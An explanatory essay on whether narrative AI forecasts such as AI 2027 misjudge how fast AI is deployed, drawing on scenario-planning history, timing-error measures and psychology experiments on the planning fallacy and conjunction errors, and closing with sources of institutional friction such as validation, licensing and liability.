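# Do narrative scenarios of AI futures misjudge how fast AI is deployed?

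## Scenarios, forecasts and the stages of deployment

AI scenarios are narratives of how artificial intelligence could develop and come into use, with events in order and usually dated. They range from a paragraph on the hospital of 2030 to *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month account by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, in which AI systems overtake people at every task during 2027. All of them imply a speed of deployment, meaning how quickly a technology goes from working to being relied on. Critics say the implied speed is usually too high because the writers leave out regulators, insurers, budgets and habits. The question here is whether the critics are right, and for the reason they give.

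Radiology is the usual example of deployment departing from a scenario. Radiologists adopted the machines and the profession kept growing, whereas in the scenario computers learn to read scans better than doctors do and hospitals stop needing radiologists. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had roughly this scenario in mind in 2016 when he said that people should stop training radiologists. Those who believed it may have been right about what the programs could do but wrong about how hospitals would use them.

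### Scenario, vignette and point forecast

According to Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, the use of scenarios in planning goes back to the 1950s, when Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, wrote out alternative paths to nuclear war. The word came from theatre and film. Planners have complained ever since that nobody agrees on its meaning. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, tested the complaint by collecting 405 statements that began "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", keeping the 77 that were definitions, and counting the words they used. They found a good deal of agreement that a scenario concerns the future and forces outside the planner's control, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story or description, and belongs to a set whose members differ in some way that matters.

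*AI 2027* fits this definition except on the last point. It has two endings, one in which the leading AI company races ahead and one in which it slows down, but they share the same earlier history, so there is only one scenario for how fast events move before the endings diverge.

A vignette is a short scenario that shows one scene or one person's situation, such as a patient's morning in that hospital of 2030. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* uses the word more broadly, to include brief histories of the world. Volunteers draft these histories and revise them until other readers stop objecting that they are unrealistic.

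A point forecast is a single checkable prediction with a date or a number, often with a probability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of point forecasts. Respondents predicted, among other things, the best score any AI system would reach by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that they predicted 88% and the actual best score was 81%.

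Each detail added to a story makes the whole story less likely to come true. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, accepts this but still writes stories, as he told Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Writing a future out in full sometimes exposes a plot hole that an abstract claim would have hidden, and sometimes shows that a series of ordinary steps leads to an outlandish outcome. He regards stories as a complement to point forecasts.

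### Whether a scenario can be wrong

Scenario planners object to any grading of their work on the grounds that scenarios are not forecasts. The classic statement comes from Pierre Wack, who directed business-environment planning at Royal Dutch/Shell from 1971 to 1981. Forecasts usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios*, so they work until a major shift, when a company needs them most. His aim was to get managers to revise their picture of how the oil market worked, not to produce better forecasts. By 1973 his team was sure that a supply disruption was coming but unsure when, so it added two "phantom" scenarios that delayed the shock by five and fifteen years, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise wrote that this style of planning "has never really been about predicting the future".

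The objection holds for a set of contrasting futures that nobody has ranked by likelihood, but such futures can still include dates. Shell's 1972 scenarios placed the oil shock in 1975, when a price agreement was to be renegotiated. Wack himself reports that it came about two years earlier, in the autumn of 1973. The scenarios had still prepared Shell's management for the shock.

The objection is weaker still for *AI 2027*, because its writers reject it. They call the story their "best guess", state that "our goal is predictive accuracy", and hope that concrete claims will let people judge years later who was right. Inference Magazine's article, also titled *AI 2027*, recommends two ways to read the story. One is as fiction, which would leave nothing to grade, but readers who take the writers at their word can grade its predictions.

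Readers of *AI 2027* need to know what its writers were guessing. The AI Futures Project explains that 2027 was the modal (single most likely) year for AI that matches people across the board, and that the team's medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Views within the group have since moved later and then earlier again. Its update of 10 November 2026, which uses "intelligence explosion" for a burst of progress that begins once AI does AI research, is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

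These labels matter when judging bias. Estimates of arrival times usually have a long tail on the late side, which puts the mode before the median. Even a perfectly calibrated writer who sets a story in the modal year will therefore find, more often than not, that events happen later than in the story. If the story is set at the 80th percentile for speed, this will happen four times in five. One slow outcome is therefore only weak evidence that such a writer is biased, though a long run of them would be stronger evidence. A reader who mistakes the story's date for the median will still expect events too early.

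It is also fairer to grade such a story on the dates of its main developments and the general amount of upheaval than on each detail. Eli Lifland, another of its writers, said in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), that the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the main points, then filled in details it knew to be improbable. He also described a problem with choosing the likeliest course each month. If something wild has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, a writer using this method will never include it, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The resulting story is too quiet to be a likely history.

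Planners disagree about whether a scenario should carry a probability. Millett writes that the intuitive school of scenario writing persuaded later generations that it cannot, but considers the question far from settled. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* rejects the either/or choice. In practice, a date described as a "best guess" gives readers enough to check.

### Five stages

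Machine translation illustrates the stages of deployment well. Capability is what the technology can do, such as turn a letter from a Polish landlord into usable English. Availability means that people can get a product that does this, such as a free phone app. Adoption is the share of people or organisations that use the technology at all, so a tourist who once pointed a phone at a menu counts. Intensity of use is how often users turn to it and for how much of their reading. Substitution is the share of the work that the technology does without a person doing or approving it, which here means the share of letters and contracts that reach their readers without a translator seeing them.

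Each stage moves at its own speed. A law firm may run every foreign document through the app for a first impression and still send each contract to a sworn translator. Adoption is then complete and intensity is high, but substitution is close to zero. Even substitution does not determine the number of translators, because when translation is cheaper, people will translate things that nobody would have paid to translate before.

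Arvind Narayanan describes similar stages in *AI as Normal Technology*. He and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The stages are, in order, methods (large language models), products (a code editor with AI built in), early adoption (individuals who make simple apps with AI) and adaptation. Narayanan sees a "big gap" between models and products.

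Much of the disagreement about speed arises because people mistake a claim about one stage for a claim about another. "AI translates as well as a professional" is a claim about capability, but many people take it to mean that translators are no longer needed. People also make the reverse mistake when they see that translators still have work and conclude that the programs must not be very good. "Half of all firms use AI" is a claim about adoption and doesn't show how much of the firms' work the software does.

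In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two camps agreed that AI would probably soon match or beat human experts on most existing tests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a superhuman score on SWE-bench does not imply that AI can start to replace software engineers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen accept that there is a gap between test scores and usefulness, but dispute its size.

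Even a careful exchange can shift from one stage of deployment to another. Collier told Kokotajlo that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long things take in the physical world, such as building chip factories. Kokotajlo answered that in a story he wrote in 2021, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly by 2026, and he puts the real number in the billions. "Penetration for sure, but I didn't say penetration", Collier replied. Kokotajlo had underestimated how fast chatbots would be adopted and, as he conceded, overestimated how fast chip factories would be built.

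### Three hypotheses in one charge

The critics make three separate claims. The pace hypothesis is that scenarios overestimate the speed of deployment more often than they underestimate it. The form hypothesis is that the story form causes the error, so the same people would have come closer with a point forecast. The friction hypothesis is that the stories leave out institutional friction, meaning delay caused by rules, liability, payment, validation, integration, work organisation and politics rather than by the technology.

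Any one of these can be false while another is true. Scenarios might date events too early because their authors are optimists, who would give equally early dates in a survey. They might also do so because the technology itself came late, even though regulators were ready for it. Kokotajlo's 2021 story is a problem for a simple version of the pace hypothesis, since it contains errors in both directions. Besides its errors about chatbots and chip factories, it has the American restrictions on chip exports to China beginning in 2024, two years after they actually did.

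The SWE-bench forecasts offer one test of the form hypothesis. *AI 2027* forecast a top score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. The survey respondents, who wrote no narrative, also forecast too high a score. One test is weak evidence, but evaluating the hypothesis requires comparisons of this kind.

Scenario writers pay more attention to obstacles to deployment than critics suggest. The announcement of an AI Impacts workshop gives "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" as an example of the criticism participants should make of one another's drafts. In *AI 2027*, early AI assistants go on sale but "struggle to get widespread usage", and the US Defense Department is slow to integrate AI because of its bureaucracy and procurement process. The remaining question is whether scenario writers allow for enough delay.

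Some forecasts exclude that delay on purpose. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) states that the group's dates for technical milestones now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The group admits that its earlier documents implied that its dates allowed for such slowdowns, when it had hardly thought about them. Anyone who repeats one of these dates without the condition presents an estimate of what is technically possible as a prediction of what will happen.

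The two camps also disagree about whether advanced AI will still spread slowly once it exists. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that it will not. In the Asterisk essay, both camps expect gradual diffusion before "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well. Past cases of adoption all involve weaker technology, so they can test only the claim the camps agree on.

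### Measuring the error

A grader can express a timing error in three ways. The simplest is years late, the time between an event's date in the story and its actual date. In *AI 2027*, the leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025; OpenAI reached that valuation in October, four months late. The ratio of levels divides the actual figure on a given date by the story's figure, so a ratio below 1 means the actual figure was lower. The pace multiplier divides the actual change over a period by the change the scenario implied, so a multiplier below 1 means the scenario was too fast. The AI Futures Project uses a multiplier of this kind to grade its own story.

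A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose that 10% of clinics use a diagnostic tool today, and that in a scenario this share reaches 50% in four years. The actual share after four years is 20%.

The ratio of levels is 20/50, or 0.40. This makes the scenario look more accurate than it was, because half of that 20% was there before the story began. The multiplier counts only the gains since then. Clinics gained 10 percentage points, while the scenario had them gaining 40, so the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

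That figure is based on the assumption that adoption is linear, which it seldom is. New tools tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest near the middle, and slowly again at the end. Replacing each share p with its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), turns the standard version, the logistic curve, into a straight line. The log-odds of 10%, 20% and 50% are −2.20, −1.39 and 0. The log-odds of adoption therefore rose by 0.81 in the clinics and by 2.20 in the scenario, which gives a multiplier of about 0.37.

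| Measure, after four years | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of levels | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Pace multiplier | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Distance behind the story's calendar | 3 years | about 2.5 years |
| Year in which clinics reach 50%, if the pace holds | year 16 | about year 11 |

The last row is the scenario's four years divided by the multiplier. With the same data, the tool arrives twelve years late on one curve and about seven years late on the other, so a grader who reports a multiplier has to say which curve they used.

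Pace multipliers are also sensitive to the starting point. *AI 2027* forecast that the SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85%, and the actual score was 74.5%. The ratio of actual to predicted levels is 0.88, but the pace multiplier is only 0.19. Readers easily confuse the two measures. In a comment at Second Thoughts, one of the *AI 2027* graders corrected someone who had read a 17% figure as the ratio of actual to predicted uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to research. The grader explained that the figure measured pace, and then described progress as "17% slower" than predicted, which taken literally is a multiplier of 0.83.

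## How telling a story sets the pace of events

Scenario writers seldom choose the overall pace of events directly. In *AI 2027* and the story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, the pace results from many smaller decisions about what happens next and how soon. Each decision can be reasonable even when the resulting pace is much too fast or, less obviously, too slow.

### The year-by-year method

In the introduction to *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, Kokotajlo, posting as kokotajlod (2021), explained that he wrote the story one year at a time. He started from the present and wrote a history of the coming year, then took that history as given and wrote the next year, and so on. He posted the years 2022 to 2026 first, to get comments, and meant to continue until the story reached a singularity, human extinction or utopia. He claimed only that he knew of no equally detailed alternative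 that he found clearly more plausible. That is a claim about the mode, the single most likely future, although the title calls the story a median.

Kokotajlo gave several reasons for working forwards. Most storytellers begin with an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events unfold from past to future and aren't arranged to make a point. He thought most serious discussion of AI's future stayed abstract, using terms such as "unipolar takeoff" (one AI project pulling far ahead of the rest). People seemed to have learned from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's "tales of doom", but Kokotajlo wanted stories with dates, durations and numbers, which those lacked. He also quoted Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, who had asked for a history that gave world GDP in every year up to an intelligence explosion. Shlegeris said he could not write a consistent one himself "for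 anything except a ridiculously fast takeoff".

Shlegeris's difficulty may affect the pace of published scenarios. The writer of a slow transition has to fill many years with events that fit together and explain why nothing decisive happened in any of them. A fast transition ends before many complications arise. If fast histories are easier to write, even honest writers will write more of them than their likelihood justifies.

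Kokotajlo acknowledged that he had to invent things to reach the level of detail he wanted, and that at numerous points he kept a development that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better and needed to move on. He expected the world to diverge from the story quickly, and wrote that anyone who took this as evidence against his judgment should produce a story from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair challenge to a rival forecaster, but it is less useful to a reader deciding whether to rely on the dates, who could use a plain estimate instead of an equally detailed story. Much of the detail did hold up. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) rates 19 of 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 as totally correct.

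*AI 2027* was written by the same method, but with far more work. The AI Futures Project wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until it reached an ending. It then discarded the draft and started again, many times according to the printed edition. Unlike Kokotajlo's single pass, this let the writers correct an early year when a problem appeared in a later one. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis by playing its participants, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They wrote the first version without aiming at a particular ending. They then added a second ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so they knew roughly where that branch was heading.

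The writers relied heavily on straight-line extrapolations of computing power, algorithmic improvement and test scores to set the dates in *AI 2027* for 2025 and 2026. From 2027 they projected faster progress because they expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then, and they warned that this part was much less predictable. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at every task during 2027. The writers described that speed as roughly their median guess and thought progress up to about five times slower or faster was plausible.

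Five times faster means about ten weeks, and five times slower means five years. Someone who gave equal weight to ten weeks, one year and five years would expect the change to take just over two years, about twice as long as in the story. The group's range extends by the same factor in both directions, but it covers many more years on the slow side. The same asymmetry appears whenever a writer adds up several uncertain steps.

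### Steps in series

Suppose a story reaches its main event through six steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. All six happen with probability 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. This is the most likely single history. A history in which one particular step fails and the rest go as expected has a probability of 0.8⁵ × 0.2, or about 0.07. But any of the six steps could be the one that fails, so the probability of exactly one failure is about 0.39, which is higher than the probability of none. A writer who always picks the most likely next step therefore produces the most likely single history, but also an unusually smooth one.

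A failed step does not necessarily cause a delay, since something quicker may replace it. To work out the timing, the writer has to consider how long each step takes. Projects can overrun by a lot but cannot take less than zero time, so their durations are often represented by a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. This distribution has a long tail of late outcomes. Suppose five steps must happen one after another, each with a median of one year and a sigma (the spread of the logarithm) of 0.8. About two thirds of such steps would take between 0.45 and 2.2 years.

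| What the writer assumes for each step | Formula, in years | One step | Five steps added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest duration (mode) | e^(−0.8²) | 0.53 | 2.6 |
| Middle duration (median) | 1 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Average duration (mean) | e^(0.8²/2) | 1.38 | 6.9 |

Adding the average durations of the five steps gives the expected total, 6.9 years, but adding their likeliest durations gives only 2.6 years, well short of the likeliest total of a little over five. If the durations are independent, the chance of completing all five steps within 2.6 years is about 1%. A story that gave every step its likeliest duration would therefore almost always be too fast, even though the writer had made no mistake about any one step.

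The gap depends on how uncertain the steps are. With a sigma of 0.4, the most likely durations add up to 4.3 years and the expected total is 5.4, so the gap is about one year instead of more than four. Overlapping steps also shorten the total. If steps tend to run late together, perhaps because they share a budget, the average stays at 6.9 years, but very long and very short totals become more common.

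Whether the year-by-year method leads to this error depends on how the writer decides that a step has happened. A writer who includes each step as soon as it is more likely than not to be finished gives every step its median duration. Five steps then take 5.0 years, still almost two years less than the average. A writer who works month by month and always chooses the most likely course runs into the problem Lifland described, in which an event that is unlikely in any single month never happens. In practice, writers judge how long an event should take to happen, and the method has no rule for whether to use the mode, median or mean.

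Kokotajlo's error about chip factories is the kind to expect when steps must happen one after another. A company has to get permission for a factory, build it, install the machines and get them working before it sells a chip. Collier told him that he had been right about the direction, since many factories were under way by 2024, but that nearly all were late. His 2021 story also has the chip shortage easing in 2024, and he agreed that it had not. One case cannot show that adding up likely durations caused the error, and Kokotajlo said his predictions about factories were too vague to grade properly.

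### Several routes to one outcome

Some outcomes do not depend on any one chain of events. Suppose there are three independent routes to an outcome, and each route's yearly chance of success stays constant however long people have been trying. The waiting time for each route is then exponential. If each route takes nine years on average, its success rate is one ninth per year. The three rates add up to one third per year, so the first success arrives after three years on average.

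A writer who follows only one of these routes, and estimates it perfectly, will expect the outcome after nine years. After three years, there is a 28% chance that this route has succeeded, but a 63% chance that at least one of the three has. The story is too slow, even though it describes its chosen route accurately, because someone else may succeed first by a route it omits.

Kokotajlo predicted that AI agents, programs that use a computer and browse the internet for long periods on their own, would arrive in 2025. In his story, companies make them by training language models to play games, including Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. He told Collier that this was "totally wrong". Companies trained their models on mathematics, coding and web research problems instead, and the agents still arrived in 2025. Had he been confident that games were the only way to make agents, the slow progress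 on that route would have led him to predict too late a date.

The gain is smaller when the routes depend on the same thing. If all three need the same scarce chips or the same court ruling, they will tend to be late together, and in the extreme case they amount to one route that takes nine years.

Waiting for all three events takes much longer than waiting for the first. Suppose a hospital can rely on a diagnostic program only after a regulator has approved it, an insurer has agreed to pay for it and engineers have connected it to the patient records. Work on all three begins at once, and each takes nine years on average, with the same exponential pattern. The first will be finished after three years on average and the last after 9 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 16.5 years. A new capability often needs only one laboratory to succeed by one method, whereas use in an institution often needs everyone's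 consent. The same writer could therefore predict that a capability will arrive too late and that institutions will use it too early.

*Regulatory Focus and the probability estimates* cites 1973 research by Bar-Hillel in which people generally overestimated the probability that several things would all happen, and underestimated the probability that at least one of several would. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman applied this to scenarios in 1983. They argued that judging probability by means of scenarios favours an outcome that comes from a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan that works, over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan.

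### Experiments on likelihood

Tversky and Kahneman also tested whether added detail makes an event seem more probable. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. The others estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. A suspension that comes with an invasion cannot be more probable than a suspension for any reason. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for an invasion and a suspension together and 0.14% for a suspension.

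Students made the same error about a natural disaster. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 of them to estimate the probability of events in the following year. Their average estimate was 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for such a flood caused by an earthquake in California. Requiring an earthquake leaves fewer ways for the flood to happen, but it also gives the flood a cause, which makes it easier to believe in.

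One objection is that nobody in these two experiments contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version. The analysts who read about Poland may have learned of a cause that the others had overlooked. If so, 0.14% was the mistaken estimate, and the added detail helped to correct it. Kokotajlo hopes that writing a future out in full will have this effect, among others.

Another of their experiments answers part of the objection, because the same people judged both versions. Tversky and Kahneman told 147 students about a health survey of men in British Columbia and asked what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Everyone in the second group is also in the first, but 65% of the students gave the second group the higher percentage. When the questions instead asked how many out of 100 men were in each group,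 only 25% of students made this error. The share fell to 11% when students also first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

Readers of AI scenarios could use that remedy too. Someone who finds the last chapter of a story convincing can imagine 100 futures that start from today and estimate how many include the story's first step, how many of those include the second, and so on. If there are six steps and each happens in 80% of the remaining futures, about 26 of the 100 include all six.

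Imagining an event, like adding detail to it, can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. Asking some students to explain why the imagined result had happened made no further difference.

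The effect can outlast the exercise and influence what people do. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment by Ross and colleagues in which participants read psychiatric case histories and then explained why the patient might later have, say, committed suicide or given money to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical but afterwards considered it more likely. In another experiment, the increased confidence was still there a week later. Hirt and Markman also cite 1982 work by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter among the studies in which such exercises changed people's behaviour as well as their estimates. Koehler's review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), attributes the increase to people temporarily assuming the hypothesis is true and looking at how well it accounts for the evidence, while neglecting the alternatives.

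Writing each year of a story by taking the previous year as given is an exercise of this kind. Going through *AI 2027* many times probably made its writers more confident in it than the arguments alone would justify. This is an inference from experiments on elections and case histories, none of which tested a long story about technology.

All of these results concern how likely an event seems, and they do not show that stories are biased towards speed. Imagining powerful AI in 2027 should make 2027 seem more probable, and imagining it in 2045 should do the same for 2045. But in Carroll's other experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. If the effect is weaker for quantities than for events,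 it may not carry over well from whether something happens to how long it takes.

Shlegeris's remark suggests that stories about the near future are easier to write. If so, people would have pictured mostly fast futures, and the imagination effect would lead them to expect events too early. This bias would come from which stories get told, so a writer patient enough to produce a detailed slow future could offset it.

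### Experiments on completion times

The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that one's own projects will finish sooner than similar projects have. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) questioned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing a thesis. Among the 33 who finished before the records ended, the average best guess was 33.9 days and the average actual time was 55.5, which gives a pace multiplier of 0.61 of the expected speed. When asked how long the thesis would take if everything went as poorly as it possibly could, the students gave an average of 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished within their own worst-case estimate.

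The students' estimates were still informative. Those who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A scenario can likewise get the order of events right and their speed wrong.

The researchers then looked at everyday tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. Students expected to finish their academic projects in 5.8 days and took 10.7. They were on average 74% certain of meeting their predictions, but only 37% did. The half of the participants who knew that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results were just as optimistic as the others, so the students do not seem to have made optimistic predictions just to look good.

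Buehler and colleagues had 78 students speak their thoughts aloud while predicting how long their work would take. In the 67 usable recordings, 71% of the thoughts were plans for getting the work done, 7% were about past projects, and 3% were about things that could go wrong. The students were telling themselves a short story in which the work proceeds without interruption. However, their predictions in this experiment were only slightly optimistic, at 6.0 days for work that took 7.1. Students who mentioned the past were no more accurate than the others, although too few mentioned it for a proper test.

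The thesis study and its successors are the experiments here that most resemble the error AI scenarios are accused of. People based a forecast on a story, left out the obstacles and finished late. But the students were predicting their own work, and most of the events in a scenario are other people's work. Buehler and colleagues also had observers predict when another student would finish, and the observers overestimated the time. If AI scenario writers are like the observers, the planning fallacy gives no reason to expect their dates to be too early, and the dates might even be too late.

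Scenario writers are probably somewhere between people predicting their own projects and outside observers. *AI 2027* opens by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who are predicting the completion of their own projects, all expect artificial general intelligence within five years. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, used to work at OpenAI. Insiders' optimism could therefore influence a scenario even if its writers had none of their own. For events outside the laboratories, such as a ministry buying software or a hospital retraining its staff, the writers are observers who may know little about the plan, so the experiment on observers is a better guide.

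Working in a group may add to the optimism. The British Psychological Society summarises a 2005 study by Buehler, Messervey and Griffin in which participants gave more optimistic time estimates when they made them as a group. Their notes afterwards suggested that the discussion had led them to think about positive things, such as their team-mates' ability. The researchers advised forecasters to collect individual estimates and combine them. The participants in that experiment shared a task, whereas in AI Impacts' workshops outsiders look for mistakes in one another's drafts.

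### The outside view

Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 that people can use two kinds of information to predict how long something will take. One is the details of the case, such as the plan, the people and the likely obstacles. The other is how long similar cases took, and a prediction that starts from this is called the outside view. A student who expects to finish a thesis in 40 days could look at the Waterloo theses, which took on average 1.64 times as long as predicted, and allow about 65 days.

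Past large projects suggest why this is useful. According to Buehler and colleagues, the planners of the Sydney Opera House said in 1957 that it would open in early 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. The building's details would have done little to help anyone foresee that particular delay, but the history of comparable buildings would at least have given some reason to expect one.

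In an experiment with 123 students, Buehler and colleagues found that remembering the past is not enough to produce the outside view. Each student had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour, and the computer secretly recorded when they finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. A recall group first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same, but also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and described a plausible way that could happen.

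The group that only made a prediction expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8. The recall group expected 5.3 and took 6.3, so thinking about the past made almost no difference. The group that had to connect the past with the present expected 7.0 and took 7.0. In this group, 60% finished by the time they predicted, compared with 29% of those who only made a prediction.

Writing a story was part of what helped the successful group, who wrote a short scenario in which they finished as late as they usually did. Unlike the students' ordinary plans, this scenario took its ending from their past record. This is in tension with Kokotajlo's rule of working forwards. By his standard, a writer who fixes the ending in advance is writing backwards, but if the ending comes from comparable cases, that may be the better way to get the timing right.

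The outside view can remove a bias on average and still predict individual cases poorly. The exercise stopped the errors from being mostly in one direction but did not make them smaller. The typical error was 1.9 days in the group that connected past and present and 1.8 days in the group that only predicted. Copying the past directly would not have worked either. The students remembered usually finishing about one day before the deadline, and Buehler and colleagues note that predicting this would have been far too pessimistic.

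For AI, the main difficulty is deciding which past cases are similar. Buehler and colleagues describe this obstacle even for ordinary tasks, since each past project can seem too different from the present one to compare. They also found that students were more likely to blame temporary, specific causes for their own late projects than for a friend's. An AI forecaster can similarly dismiss the comparison with electricity because AI is software, or with self-driving cars because the technology was not ready at the time, and these explanations will sometimes be correct.

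Kokotajlo and Collier disagreed about this choice. Collier said that at almost any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that they would not live through an industrial revolution. Kokotajlo accepted that, but argued that economists who relied on the same scepticism two hundred years ago would have rejected everything that has happened since. "You have to choose one", he said of the possible trend lines. Economic growth above 10% a year looks absurd if one extrapolates recent growth rates, but less so if one notices, as he does, that the growth rate itself has risen over the centuries.

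The problem is less severe for the spread of current AI products. To estimate how long hospitals will take to buy a new diagnostic program, a forecaster can look at how long they took to buy earlier ones, and argue about how much faster they will buy this one. For AI that outperforms people at everything, the two sides don't agree on any comparable case. The outside view is therefore most useful for the part of a scenario before such AI exists.

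### Writing more than one scenario

Scenario planners usually write several stories to avoid the danger of relying on one. This seems to do little to change how quickly people expect to finish their own work. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, asked 81 students to describe how they would complete a school assignment. Some wrote a best case, some a worst case and some a realistic account. The students then predicted when they would actually finish.

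The realistic accounts closely resembled the best cases and mentioned about half a problem each on average, while the worst cases mentioned nearly six. Yet the students who had written worst cases gave much the same final predictions as everyone else. Overall, 67% finished later than they had predicted, and 20% missed the deadline although nobody had expected to. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students rated the plausibility of their own worst cases at 4.2 and their realistic accounts at 8.6. Independent readers also found the worst cases less plausible. The worst cases were inaccurate too, with finishing times that were too late by about as much as those in the other accounts were too early.

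In later experiments, Newby-Clark and colleagues had students write several scenarios each, and the pessimistic ones still had no effect on the students' predictions of when they would finish. People asked to predict when somebody else would finish did take pessimistic scenarios into account. The researchers concluded that people disregard such scenarios about themselves because they want to finish early.

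Several stories do help people judge likelihood. Hirt and Markman found that people who explained two hypothetical outcomes of an event gave less biased estimates than people who explained only one. Any plausible second outcome worked, even if it was not the opposite of the first, apparently because it led people to think of further possibilities themselves. Implausible outcomes were less effective. A perfunctory "slow" version of an AI scenario may therefore do little to correct readers' estimates unless the delay is as believable as the progress in the original.

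In their survey of earlier research, Newby-Clark and colleagues list three studies, including Schoemaker's 1993 experiments, in which considering several scenarios lowered people's confidence in their predictions, and two in which it raised their confidence. The difference may lie in who wrote the scenarios, since participants who wrote their own became less confident, while those who received them from the researchers became more confident. One study found that considering scenarios improved accuracy, one found that it reduced accuracy, and two, including Schoemaker's, found no effect. Lower confidence is still useful to people who were overconfident, even if their central estimate doesn't change.

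If that explanation is right, the benefit goes mostly to the writers. A planning team that argues over three futures may become suitably unsure of all of them, while the executive who receives the finished set becomes more confident. Readers of *AI 2027* are in the executive's position. They also get no alternative timeline for the events before its two endings diverge, whereas Shell's planners added phantom scenarios in which the oil shock came later. The shock depended on governments and oil producers, so Shell's managers were judging other people's actions. Newby-Clark and colleagues found that people do pay attention to a less welcome story in that situation.

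## Why use lags behind capability

A writer who wants a believable delay in a story needs to know what would cause it. Some sources of institutional friction delay adoption by the first customers or slow its spread afterwards, and a few keep people doing part of the work however good the technology gets.

### Sources of friction

Even if a program could check a company's accounts as well as a trained auditor, an audit firm would have to validate it before relying on it, because the developer tested it on other companies' accounts. Companies close their accounts once a year, so a trial on one full set takes a year no matter how fast the program runs. Skipping the trial is risky. The AI Futures Project quotes an example from its critics, a sepsis predictor that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

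Licensing rules also slow deployment. In many countries, only a registered auditor may sign an audit report. Until legislators change that, a person has to approve every audit, so a program can't replace the auditor even if it does all the checking.

Liability can also slow adoption. If an AI program misses a fraud in an audit, investors will sue the firm that used it. The firm's insurer sets premiums from past claims, but it has none for audits done this way, so it may charge a lot or refuse cover. Insurers will build up a claims record only after some firms have used the program with expensive insurance or none.

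Hourly billing can also discourage AI use. An auditor who bills by the hour loses income when a program halves the hours, and has to pay for the program as well. Operating costs are constraining AI use at several companies, according to FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026), which summarises an annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey.

The firm's clients keep their ledgers in old software, and someone has to connect each system to the new program. Replacing old systems can take decades when many organisations must act together. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. In Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, American employees report larger productivity gains where AI fits well into existing systems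 and managers actively support it.

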